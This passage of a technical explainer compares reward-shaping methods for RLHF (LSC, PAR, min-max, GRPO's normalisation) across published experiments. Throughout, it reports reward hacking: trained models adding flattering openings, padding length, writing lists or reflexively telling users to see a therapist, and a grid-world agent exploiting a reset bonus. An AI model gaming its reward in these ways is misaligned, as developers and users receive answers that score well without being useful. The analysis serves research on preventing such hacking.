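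Both groups tested their curves without a separate reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward when they used zero as the reference for every prompt. Centring the raw reward made no difference, as the tilting formula predicts. Fu and colleagues found that centred versions of tanh and the sigmoid had higher win rates than uncentred ones. An uncentred curve, like the cap in the earlier example, can put every answer to a prompt on its flat part, so the model learns little from that prompt.

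### What happens to bad answers

LSC and PAR reflect different aims at low scores, where LSC stays steep and PAR goes flat. PAR's slope equals LSC's slope multiplied by the estimated chance of beating the reference, so the slopes are nearly equal when that chance is close to 1 and diverge as it approaches 0.

Suppose a developer can raise that chance from 1% to 11% on one prompt, or from 80% to 90% on another. Under PAR, either improvement adds 0.1 to the reward. Under LSC, the first adds 2.4, about 20 times as much as the second, which adds 0.12. PAR therefore suits a developer who wants the model to win as many comparisons as possible, while LSC suits one who cares most about avoiding terrible answers.

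LSC's unlimited penalties could make training less stable. An answer 20 points below the reference gets a reward of about −20, and in PPO the critic has to predict such values. PAR gives that answer almost the same reward as one 5 points below the reference. The critic then doesn't have to predict large negative values, but a model that has begun to write very bad answers gets hardly any extra reward for making them slightly less bad.

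### PAR's two principles

Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it satisfies two principles. The reward should be bounded, because large rewards are hard for the critic to learn. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. A centred reward starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The evidence given for the first principle is that lower caps on the reward reduced hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, but that is little evidence for bounding the reward, since a KL penalty doesn't bound it.

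How much PAR flattens the reward also depends on the KL coefficient, which was only 0.005 in these experiments. PAR turns a centred reward of 1.4 into 0.80 and one of 5 into 0.99. Dividing the gap by 0.005 gives about 38, so an ideally trained model would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by more than 10^16. The curve makes much difference to the optimum only above about 5, where any further increase in score can multiply the odds by at most 4.

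The optimum under PAR therefore still lies far inside the range where Fu and colleagues found the reward model's estimates unreliable. PAR's benefits in their experiments must come mainly from the path training takes, and they report that PAR prolongs good performance more than it raises the peak.

Fu and colleagues support the first principle with a theorem. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, and the discount factor γ is below 1, the variance of the return (the discounted sum of rewards still to come) is at most

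1 / (1 − γ)²

The discounted rewards add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). The variance of any quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the square of the interval's width, which gives the bound of 1/(1 − γ)² on the variance of the return.

Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so their bound is one million. The bound is loose because it allows for a reward of size 1 at every token, whereas PAR gives a single reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of the answer. The variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25 for any γ. At γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the theorem gives no bound.

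The theorem isn't a reason to prefer a curve either. If no score exceeds 100 in size, dividing every raw score by more than 100 also keeps the final reward between −1 and 1. The condition also covers the KL penalty at each token, which has no fixed limit, so Fu and colleagues have to assume that the penalty's coefficient is small enough. Their measurements are better evidence than the theorem. The critic's prediction errors were smaller and steadier under PAR than under the raw reward.

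### Hacking below the bound

A limit on the reward does nothing to prevent exploits that stay below it. Suppose a flattering opening raises an answer's centred reward from 0 to 2 without making the answer more useful. PAR's reward then rises from 0.50 to 0.88, about three-quarters of the largest possible increase from 0.50.

Fu and colleagues tested a sigmoid reward that they had shifted to the right and made steeper. It was still bounded, but it stayed close to 0 up to a centred reward of about 2, then climbed to nearly 1 by about 4. The model learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. The curve was steepest at 3, where the reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference is 95%. The incentive to raise the score was therefore strongest where the scores were already unreliable.

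In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested bounded rewards in a much simpler setting, with no language model. An agent trained with PPO had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned a bonus for relieving three artificial needs: seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors. The bonus at each step was the reduction in the sum of the squared needs. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus in an episode can't exceed the starting sum, 0.75.

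Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, it learned in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it. The bound held throughout, and in replays of the first task the agents collected 93–96% of the maximum bonus while mostly failing to finish the task.

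The agents would have earned more by finishing the task. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, pressing the reset once or twice and also solving the task earned at least 1.46, about twice what the agents received. The best behaviour under this reward therefore still completes the task, so the failure lies in the learning process. The agents hadn't learned to press the reset constantly either, as their choices stayed close to random and in some settings they pressed it less often than a random agent would. The easy bonus probably left them too little incentive to discover the longer route to the goal.

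This result may not carry over to RLHF. Metoyer's bonus was bounded because its terms cancel, not because of a saturating curve, and a language model starts with far more ability than an untrained agent in a grid. But the result still refutes the general claim that a bounded reward is safe because an exploit can earn only a limited amount. Safety depends on how that amount compares with the reward for doing the task properly, and on how easily the learner finds the exploit and the proper solution.

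Penalizing the exploit worked better than limiting the reward from it. With a penalty of 0.01 for each reset, the agent learned the first task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 it did so in all 20. Metoyer could set that penalty because the exploit was a single, known action. With a language model, the developer first has to work out which feature of the answers is earning undeserved reward.

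## Which reward shapes did best when compared?

Fu and colleagues compared six rewards, and PAR had the best final scores. Training on the raw reward produced a nearly useless model, and training on LSC produced one that scored slightly below the starting model. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had found LSC better than the raw reward at every level of drift. The two groups set the KL penalty differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement about LSC.

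### LSC against the raw reward

Wang and colleagues used two sets of conversations from Anthropic. In one, people had chosen the more helpful of two replies (44,000 comparisons), and in the other, the less harmful (42,000). They used half of each set to train a reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, which has only 220 million parameters. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of Google's PaLM 2 family. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness set.

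They ran PPO for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for every run to converge, and repeated it with eight KL coefficients for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. They chose different coefficients for the raw and LSC rewards so that both sets of runs would end at similar distances from the reference model. The ranges below are converted from the values they list.

| Task | KL coefficients, raw reward | KL coefficients, LSC |
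|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.088 to 0.285 | 0.020 to 0.140 |
| Harmlessness | 0.203 to 0.471 | 0.033 to 0.285 |

Wang and colleagues intended the ranges of penalty coefficients for helpfulness to cover the same span of drift. If the ranges do, the raw reward needed about four times LSC's coefficient where the penalty was weakest and twice where it was strongest. With one shared coefficient, the comparison would have been between models that had drifted very different distances.

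Two other models judged the results. The first was T5-XXL, a much larger version of T5-base that was trained on the same comparisons. An answer won on helpfulness if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the reference model's answers, and it won on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The second was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model. Wang and colleagues showed it one answer from the trained model and one from the reference model and asked which was better. They sampled eight verdicts with the answers in each order and took the majority.

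LSC had higher win rates than the raw reward on both tasks, according to both judges, at every level of drift. The T5-XXL result is weaker evidence than it looks because that judge learned from the same comparisons as the reward model and may share some of its errors. On helpfulness, the judge's pass mark was also the 85th percentile, which is the standard LSC trains the model to beat. Neither problem applies to the PaLM 2 judge, and the results were consistent when Wang and colleagues tried other pass marks.

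They also compared the scores of models with about the same drift, and the one trained with LSC had fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. To see whether high scores were deserved, they sorted answers into 20 bins by the reward model's score and checked how T5-XXL scored each bin. LSC reduced overoptimisation most clearly among the highest-scoring answers.

Some of the undeserved reward came from two easily recognised habits. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to write lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, whatever the question. Both habits were much less common with LSC.

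Wang and colleagues compared models at similar drift, so their results are good evidence that the curve itself helped. However, the results come from one small language model and two weak reward models, and no people judged the answers.

### Six rewards after one epoch

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts). They used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, for every reward.

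DeepSeek-V3 judged the models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compared their answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The win rates in the table are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations out of 10.

The last two columns show the results of stopping each run early. For these, Fu and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

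| Reward | AlpacaEval, end of epoch | MT-Bench, end of epoch | AlpacaEval, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 70.5% | 4.94 |
| Meanstd | 0.03% | 1.51 | 69.9% | 4.90 |
| Clip | 0% | 1.26 | 70.6% | 4.92 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 | 72.2% | 4.89 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 | 69.0% | 4.81 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 69.4% | 4.93 |

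By the end of the epoch, the raw, standardised (Meanstd) and clipped rewards had ruined the model and made its answers two to three and a half times as long as at the start. LSC had done much less damage. The model trained with it gave answers about 70% longer than at the start, had a win rate of 53.8% before the correction for length, and still scored higher than the starting model on MT-Bench.

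PAR beat min-max by 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it, a little less than the five points claimed in the abstract. PAR and min-max both did better than WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models (here five) and reached 60.7%.

With early stopping, the order changes. LSC comes first, the raw reward is slightly ahead of PAR, and only 3.3 points separate the best from the worst. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. PAR's final model scored higher on both benchmarks than the checkpoint chosen as its best.

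The large differences in the table are therefore between runs that nobody stopped early. They still matter in practice because stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy judge during training, and a developer who watches only the proxy reward will see it rise throughout.

### Ceilings, centring and a second epoch

Fu and colleagues tested the two principles behind PAR separately. To test the first, that the reward should be bounded, they capped the raw score at different fixed ceilings, including 5, and trained for two epochs. Lower ceilings led to less reward hacking and higher win rates.

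Clip also caps the reward, yet it ended at 0%, probably because its cap stays one standard deviation above the running mean, which rises as the model improves. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the cap rises from 3.5 to 7.5 as the mean goes from 2 to 6, so the model still has an incentive to keep raising its scores. With a cap fixed at 5, the model gains nothing by raising a score above 5.

The position of the cap mattered because reward hacking began at similar proxy rewards under several reward shapes. With the raw reward, Meanstd, Clip and LSC, win rates fell once the proxy reward reached about 6. With PAR and min-max, the proxy reward stayed below that level throughout the first epoch.

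The second principle is that the reward should rise quickly and then level off. Several S-shaped curves that do this performed about as well as PAR: centred tanh, sigmoids two and three times as steep, and a polynomial fitted to the sigmoid. The exact formula seems to matter little as long as the curve starts steep at the reference answer's score and then flattens. Centring still mattered, since a sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference answer per prompt.

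Min-max, WARM and PAR did best in the first epoch. In the second, win rates under min-max and WARM declined, while PAR kept the highest win rate throughout.

### Scale or curvature?

Min-max is linear, so its 67.0% can't come from flattening high scores. Meanstd is also linear, but it ended at 0.03%. The two differ only in the constants they subtract and divide by, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimum, so the obvious explanation for the gap is the divisor.

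Min-max divides by the full range of scores so far, which is much larger than the standard deviation Meanstd divides by and can only grow. Dividing the reward by a number has the same optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient by that number. Suppose the KL coefficient is 0.005, the standard deviation is 2 and the range is 20. Meanstd then acts like the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.01, and min-max like the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.1.

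Fu and colleagues tried both of those values, among others, with the raw reward, and going from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. The standard deviation and range here are only illustrative, but they show how min-max could succeed just by strengthening the penalty.

Shrinking the reward may also make the critic's task easier. It probably has less direct effect on the size of the model's updates, because Fu and colleagues' PPO code normalises the advantages.

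PAR shrinks the reward too. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so at the start of training a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.02 would with the raw reward. Part of PAR's advantage over the raw reward could also come from scale.

The tanh result suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. Centred tanh has a slope of 1 at the reference answer's score, the same as the raw reward, so at first it leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged. It still did about as well as PAR. Unlike the raw reward, it flattens at high scores, where the model can gain almost nothing by pushing its scores higher.

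The second epoch gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Min-max, which never flattens, declined, as would be expected if curvature protects a long run. But a linear reward with a stronger KL penalty might have done just as well. Testing this would require the missing comparison of PAR and the raw reward over two epochs, with the best KL coefficient for each.

Fu and colleagues also explain PAR's stability with a theorem about noise in the updates. An answer could be rewarded with 1 if it beats the reference answer and 0 if it loses, where the chance of winning is the sigmoid of the centred reward. According to the theorem, using that probability itself as the reward gives the least noisy updates of all rewards with the same average.

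The theorem is true, but it compares the sigmoid only with noisier rewards that have the same average. If the probability is 0.8, a reward of 0.8 every time varies less than a reward of 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. Tanh, LSC and the raw reward have different averages, so the theorem doesn't show how PAR compares with them.

Fu and colleagues also put the raw reward at a disadvantage by tuning their training settings so that the proxy reward would keep growing. This is a reasonable way to study reward hacking, since a run that stalls early may never show any. But such settings tend to push the score into the range where it is unreliable, and a developer who tuned for the win rate would probably choose others.

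### Why LSC did well in one comparison and badly in the other

The simplest explanation is that LSC had too weak a penalty in the second comparison. Fu and colleagues trained it with a coefficient of 0.005. In the experiments described above, the lowest value that Wang and colleagues used for LSC was 0.020, four times as large. The two reward models may spread their scores differently, so the coefficients aren't exactly comparable, but both were trained to give scores whose differences are log-odds.

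Using the same penalty coefficient for LSC and PAR also makes the comparison uneven, because LSC has the steeper curve over most of the range. If scores on a prompt again have a standard deviation of 2, the slope for an average answer is 0.89 with LSC and 0.25 with PAR, so the same penalty restrains LSC much less at the start of training.

The relative difference is even larger at high scores. LSC measures answers against the 85th percentile, about 2.1 points above the average, so an answer 5 points above the average is only 2.9 points above LSC's reference. For that answer, LSC's slope is 0.051 and PAR's is 0.0066. Both incentives are small, but LSC's is more than seven times as large, and the answer's score is near the range where Fu and colleagues saw hacking begin.

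If this is right, a lower reference or a larger KL coefficient should have kept the LSC model good for longer in their experiment. Running LSC at 0.02 would be an easy way to test this. The early-stopping results fit this explanation, because LSC's best checkpoint had the highest AlpacaEval win rate of all. LSC could produce a good model in this setting too, but the model got worse as training continued under such a weak penalty.

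The groups also tested rewards differently. Wang and colleagues let every run converge and used the KL penalty to control how far the policy moved from the reference model. Fu and colleagues fixed the penalty and measured the performance that remained after a set amount of training. A reward that needs a stronger penalty than the fixed one can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Other differences probably mattered less. The two groups estimated the 85th percentile in different ways. They also used different base models, datasets and judges, and neither paper separates their effects.

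### Comparing shapes at the same drift

The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the size of the reward, so using the same coefficient for every reward doesn't make the comparison fair. Holding it at 0.005 while replacing the raw score with a number between 0 and 1 changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward as well as the reward's shape, and we can't tell from the results which change was responsible.

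A better design is to train models on each reward with several KL coefficients, measure how far each model drifts from the starting model, and compare win rates at equal drift. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses most of this design to compare a new training algorithm with PPO. It varies the KL coefficient on a summarisation task and a dialogue task, then plots each model's score against its KL divergence from the starting model. The two algorithms perform very similarly on both tasks.

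The scores in that plot come from a reward model. They are adequate for comparing how well algorithms optimise a given reward, but not for comparing reward shapes, because a model that hacked the reward would appear to be the best. Comparing shapes requires a separate judge, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The main drawback is the number of training runs. Wang and colleagues needed 28 to compare two rewards on two tasks, but four would have been enough with a fixed coefficient.

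Comparing rewards at a fixed coefficient can still be useful, because many developers won't search for the best value. For them, a reward that works over a wide range of coefficients is helpful even if a carefully tuned raw reward could match it. PAR's good results with a very weak penalty suggest that it may work over such a range, but testing this would take runs at several coefficients. Even if they confirmed it, they would support only the claim that PAR is easier to tune, not that it produces better models.

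### Indirect evidence from other groups

Other groups' work from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to scale and curvature, though none of it directly repeats these comparisons. Two of the most relevant papers are about image generators.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compares two reward shapes using the same reward model, UnifiedReward. When a model is trained to maximise UnifiedReward's scores, its images drift towards a dark style. The drift is much weaker when UnifiedReward scores a group of images and each image's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

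Scale is an unlikely explanation, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any linear rescaling within a group. Replacing scores with win rates changes the spacing between rewards. Suppose four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.80. With the scores as rewards, GRPO gives the top image an advantage of 1.70 and the second-best −0.32, so training discourages the second-best image. With win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as rewards, their advantages are 1.34 and 0.45, so the one unusually high score no longer dominates the update.

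PAR compares an answer with fixed reference answers, so its reward levels off as the model improves. This doesn't happen with a win rate within the group, because some image always comes first. The experiment supports reducing the influence of extreme scores, but it therefore doesn't test PAR's claim that the incentive should fade during training.

*GARDO* (2025) is evidence that scale matters too. It trains an image generator without dividing by the standard deviation, which reduces reward hacking and improves the images on quality measures not used in training, while the proxy reward stays high. The division can turn tiny differences between scores into large advantages. If four images score within 0.01 of one another, the best still gets about the same advantage as if the gaps were a hundred times as wide. But removing the division didn't stop the hacking completely, and the full method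 also applies a KL penalty selectively.

The ranking of methods may also depend on the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of limiting reward hacking in Qwen 2.5 language models, using several reward models of different accuracy. One method penalises large gradients, and the other periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version. The gradient penalty still works well when the reward model is less accurate, but replacing the reference model does slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there is less hacking to prevent.

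The same could happen with reward shapes. Fu and colleagues' reward model made many errors that a flat curve could protect against. With a more accurate reward model, training on the raw reward would probably keep working for longer, and PAR's advantage at the end of the epoch would be smaller.

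## Does flattening help with every model and algorithm?

Flattening helps most when the algorithm trains a critic and the base model is prone to collapse. Fu and colleagues found this in a second set of experiments that compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models. PAR prevented several collapses under PPO and A2C. It made less difference under GRPO, where the raw reward gave slightly better final results on one model.

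### Four models and three algorithms

These experiments used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. GPT-5-nano compared the trained models' answers with those of their starting models on 256 test prompts. Fu and colleagues also trained each model with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which has no separate reward to reshape.

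| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines gradually; PAR keeps improving | Raw collapses to 40%; PAR stays near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw collapses to 0%; PAR stable | Raw collapses to 0%; PAR stable | Both decline slightly near the end |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Raw falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62% |
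| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Raw ends near 84%, PAR near 81% |

The percentages are win rates. The proxy reward also fell in the runs that collapsed. On Gemma2-2B under A2C, the raw run's proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate declined, which is ordinary reward hacking. The proxy reward then dropped to about 1.7 because training had become unstable. Hacking can't explain that drop, since a model that exploits the reward model gets high scores.

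All four collapses happened with the raw reward and a critic, which suggests the critic was involved. But the algorithms also ran at different learning rates. On Llama3.1-8B, the language model's learning rate under GRPO was ten times its rate under PPO and twenty times its rate under A2C. This might be why the raw reward led to hacking under GRPO but not under A2C.

The fairest comparison between PPO and GRPO is on Gemma2-9B, where both used the same learning rate for the language model and trained for a tenth of an epoch. With the raw reward, the win rate fell to zero under PPO but only slightly under GRPO.

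Qwen3-4B-Base never collapsed. Fu and colleagues guess that earlier reasoning training had made it less sensitive to the reward's shape, although "Base" normally marks a version released before any reinforcement learning. The raw reward's three-point lead under GRPO could easily be due to chance, with only 256 test prompts. PAR's ten-point lead on Llama3.1-8B is harder to dismiss as chance, but PAR was hacked there too, though less badly.

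DPO did well without reward flattening. It reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above PAR's 62% under GRPO, and had the highest final win rate on Gemma2-9B. But PAR with PPO beat DPO on Gemma2-2B, and both GRPO runs on Qwen3-4B-Base beat DPO's 77%.

Fu and colleagues write that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of a run's best checkpoint, consistent with their earlier results. Good performance lasts longer with PAR, so a developer can stop training a little early or late without losing much. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the reward curve levels off, which requires no outside judge.

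Two of the paper's authors checked GPT-5-nano's verdicts by each judging the same 200 pairs of answers from the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. They gave the trained model win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, compared with GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 between the authors and GPT-5-nano and 0.53 between the two authors.

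This supports the judge's average win rate more than its individual verdicts. It doesn't test the comparison between rewards, because every trained answer came from a successful PAR run. It's unclear whether people would have seen the same decline in the raw runs.

### Why extreme scores can destabilise a critic

A critic learns by regression, which adjusts its prediction V to reduce (V − G)², where G is the answer's actual return. If the critic predicts 2 and the answer scores 6, the error is 4 and its square is 16. If the reference answer scores 2, PAR turns scores of 2 and 6 into rewards of 0.50 and 0.98. The error is then 0.48 and its square is 0.23, about 70 times smaller.

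The critic's errors also affect the language model through the advantages. If the critic predicts 2 and two answers score 4 and 6, both have positive advantages, so training raises the probability of both, including the worse one. When Fu and colleagues' PPO code normalises the advantages, it removes an error shared by the whole batch. Their A2C algorithm has neither this step nor PPO's limits on update size.

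Without normalisation, smaller rewards also produce smaller updates to the language model, so part of PAR's stability under A2C may again come from the smaller scale of its rewards.

The critic can't fully explain reward hacking either, since GRPO has no critic and the raw reward still led to hacking under GRPO on Llama3.1-8B. A bounded reward can keep a critic stable, but the reward model's errors remain with any algorithm.

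### What GRPO does to a curve

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a linear rescaling. It doesn't cancel a curve, but it removes much of the curve's flatness. The table gives an example with a group of five answers, the group size Fu and colleagues used. The last column shows the same group after training has raised every score by 5.

| Centred reward | Advantage, raw | PAR reward | Advantage, PAR | Advantage, PAR, with all scores 5 higher |
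|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.08 | 0.269 | −1.55 | −1.88 |
| 0 | −0.66 | 0.500 | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.731 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.881 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 0.998 | 1.23 | 0.85 |

With the raw reward, the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 2.42. The answer that scores 6 dominates the update, and training discourages the middle answer, which scores 1. PAR reduces the top answer's advantage by a third and makes the middle answer's advantage positive. If the 6 is a mistake by the reward model, this is an improvement.

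Adding 5 to every score leaves the raw advantages unchanged but moves the PAR rewards to between 0.982 and 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. Saturation should leave almost no incentive to raise the score further, but dividing by the standard deviation restores advantages of the usual size.

As scores keep rising, GRPO's advantages settle into a fixed pattern instead of fading. For a large centred reward c, PAR is about e^(−c) below 1. Raising every score by another 5 divides all these gaps by about 148, and GRPO cancels that common factor. The same happens with LSC, which at high scores is about e^(−c) below its maximum of 0.

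PAR therefore still limits the influence of an unusually high score under GRPO, but it no longer weakens the incentive to improve once the model's answers are good enough. The KL penalty doesn't make up for this, because Fu and colleagues' GRPO code adds it separately, after the division. The loss of this effect may explain why PAR helps less under GRPO just as well as the absence of a critic does. Running PAR under GRPO without the division would help distinguish the two explanations.

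Unlike a smooth curve, a hard cap can remove the incentive entirely. If all five answers score above the cap, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. Just below the cap, though, small differences can have large effects. With a cap of 5, suppose one answer scores 4.9 and the other four score above 5. The first misses the cap by only 0.1 but gets an advantage of −2, while the others get 0.5 each.

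Applying a strictly increasing curve to the rewards makes no difference in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the better answer gets 1 and the worse one gets −1. Such a curve also makes no difference to right-or-wrong rewards in a group of any size, because there are only two values to rescale.

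The division can also distort a carefully chosen curve. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with rewards called proper scoring rules, which are highest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. One of them, the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

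Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model produces forecasts of 89% and 91%. If the event happens, the higher forecast earns 0.004 more than the lower one. If it doesn't, the higher forecast earns 0.036 less. The loss is nine times as large as the gain but one-ninth as likely, so the two forecasts earn the same on average. GRPO's division makes the gain and the loss the same size. The higher forecast then earns more on average because it does better nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

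*AlphaBet* reports this kind of overconfidence. With the division, forecasts got steadily worse on both scoring rules tested, including the one each run had not trained on. The accuracy of the model's top choice barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### When answers score nearly alike

Without the division, a flat reward can make learning very slow. The gradient of the average reward is

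E[(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y)]

where r̄ is the mean reward for the prompt and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of r multiplied by the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y). If the model's likely answers all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

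Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the gradient can't then recover quickly as training continues. If V is the average variance of the rewards on each prompt at the start, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

with the other features of the task held fixed. In the example above, raising all the scores by 5 reduces the variance of the PAR rewards from 0.069 to 0.000044. If every prompt had rewards like these, the minimum time would be about 12 times as long. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so actual training could take much longer.

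To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong public reward model as the gold standard and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group but doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation. They built a perfectly accurate but flat reward by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which changed no rankings. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the starting model's answers, and put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

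Training on the flat reward improved the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary reward models improved the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward's variance and the improvement in the gold score was 0.83. It was only 0.26 to 0.41 in three repeats with a different starting model or gold standard, and each of these correlations is based on only a few reward models.

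These results support steep rewards only for short runs. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models, and hacking could make it fall. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting model. A developer who flattens high scores accepts slower learning there in exchange for more protection against hacking. The loss of gradient is therefore partly intended, but it is a drawback when the flat part of the curve covers answers that still need to improve.

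The experiment with the flat reward would probably not have the same result with GRPO. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores on each prompt. Multiplying every score on a prompt by 0.001 shrinks that standard deviation by the same factor, so the division would restore the advantages to their usual size.

But dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges small errors as much as real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting noise in GRPO's updates. For a fixed amount of reward noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on the prompt, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

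This problem arises when the answers really are about equally good, and it affects the raw reward too. A saturating curve doesn't cause it by itself, because the curve shrinks the reward model's errors along with the real differences.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division for this reason when they trained Llama models with a reward model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.7% for standard GRPO. But the method also rewards answers for differing from one another, so the gain can't all be credited to removing the division.

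A more extreme case comes from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to write lists of recommendations. Each list's reward depends on how many people had named the recommended item. If only one list in a group earns a reward, its advantage is the same whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. The paper describes this amplification of small rewards as a worst case. One run with Llama-3.2-3B broke down, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the method also controlled for length.

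The paper also tries dividing by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. With PAR, this shared divisor would let prompts with saturated rewards count for less than the others. It would still enlarge small differences if rewards had saturated for nearly every prompt in the batch.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the division may hardly matter in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing both the division and GRPO's adjustment for answer length raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.9% with one random seed and to 54.4% with another, so the effect was no larger than the variation between seeds.

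### When every answer already succeeds

If every answer in a group gets exactly the same reward, no divisor can help, because there is no difference to enlarge. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens with right-or-wrong rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same mark with probability

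p^G + (1 − p)^G

When a model writes eight answers to a problem and all of them get the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal. The chance of this is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. The average was 44% across about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates.

Bay and Yearick also explain the division's effect on the remaining groups. When groups are large, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. The slope of this curve is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 95%. The objective therefore gets steeper near a perfect success rate, whereas a saturating curve would get flatter. This does little harm when a program checks the answers reliably, but a reward model's high scores are less trustworthy.

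In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can still learn from problems it already solves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B only on mathematics problems that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
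|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two zeros added to the rewards | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three zeros added to the rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Standard GRPO still helped a little, presumably because the models sometimes failed on problems that they had previously solved eight times in a row.

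Adding imaginary zeros to a group's rewards gives every correct answer a positive advantage without ranking the correct answers against each other. This helped the smaller model. The larger model still did worse than with standard GRPO, and with two zeros it did worse than with no training at all, so restoring the size of the advantages was not enough.

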